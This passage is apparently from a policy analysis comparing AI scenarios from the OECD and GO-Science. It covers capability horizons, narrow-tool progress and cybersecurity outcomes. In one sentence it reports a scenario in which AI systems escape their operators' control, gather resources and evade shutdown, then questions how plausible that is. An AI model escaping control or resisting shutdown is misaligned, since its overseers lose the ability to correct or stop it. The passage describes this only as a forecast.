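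AI is already more capable than the first OECD scenario describes. Hobbs and colleagues based the scenario on information available up to October 2025. METR's 27-hour horizon for late 2026 is almost seven times as long as the 4 hours in the scenario. The two sets of tasks differ, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. A stall beginning in 2027 would therefore leave the world with far more capable models than the scenario describes.

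In "AI as a Narrow Tool", a variation on Progress Stalls, models keep improving at mathematics and coding but can't carry out long plans or apply their skills widely. Hacking could therefore improve even though general progress had stopped.

GO-Science gives both of its slow futures 1 out of 5 for capability, but it gives Slow Burn 4 for security and Open Frontier only 2. In Slow Burn, AI helps defenders find and fix flaws quickly. In Open Frontier, criminals and governments automate attacks that last for weeks, and some AI systems escape their operators' control, gather resources and evade shutdown.

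These scores come from assumptions and expert judgement, so they don't prove that wider access would cause the extra harm. The escaped systems are also hard to reconcile with GO-Science's description of AI that still needs people to step in occasionally. The cyberattacks are easier to believe, because open-weight models could already build complete attacks in 2026. Limiting the damage would depend largely on how quickly organisations installed security fixes, which a stall in AI research would not speed up.
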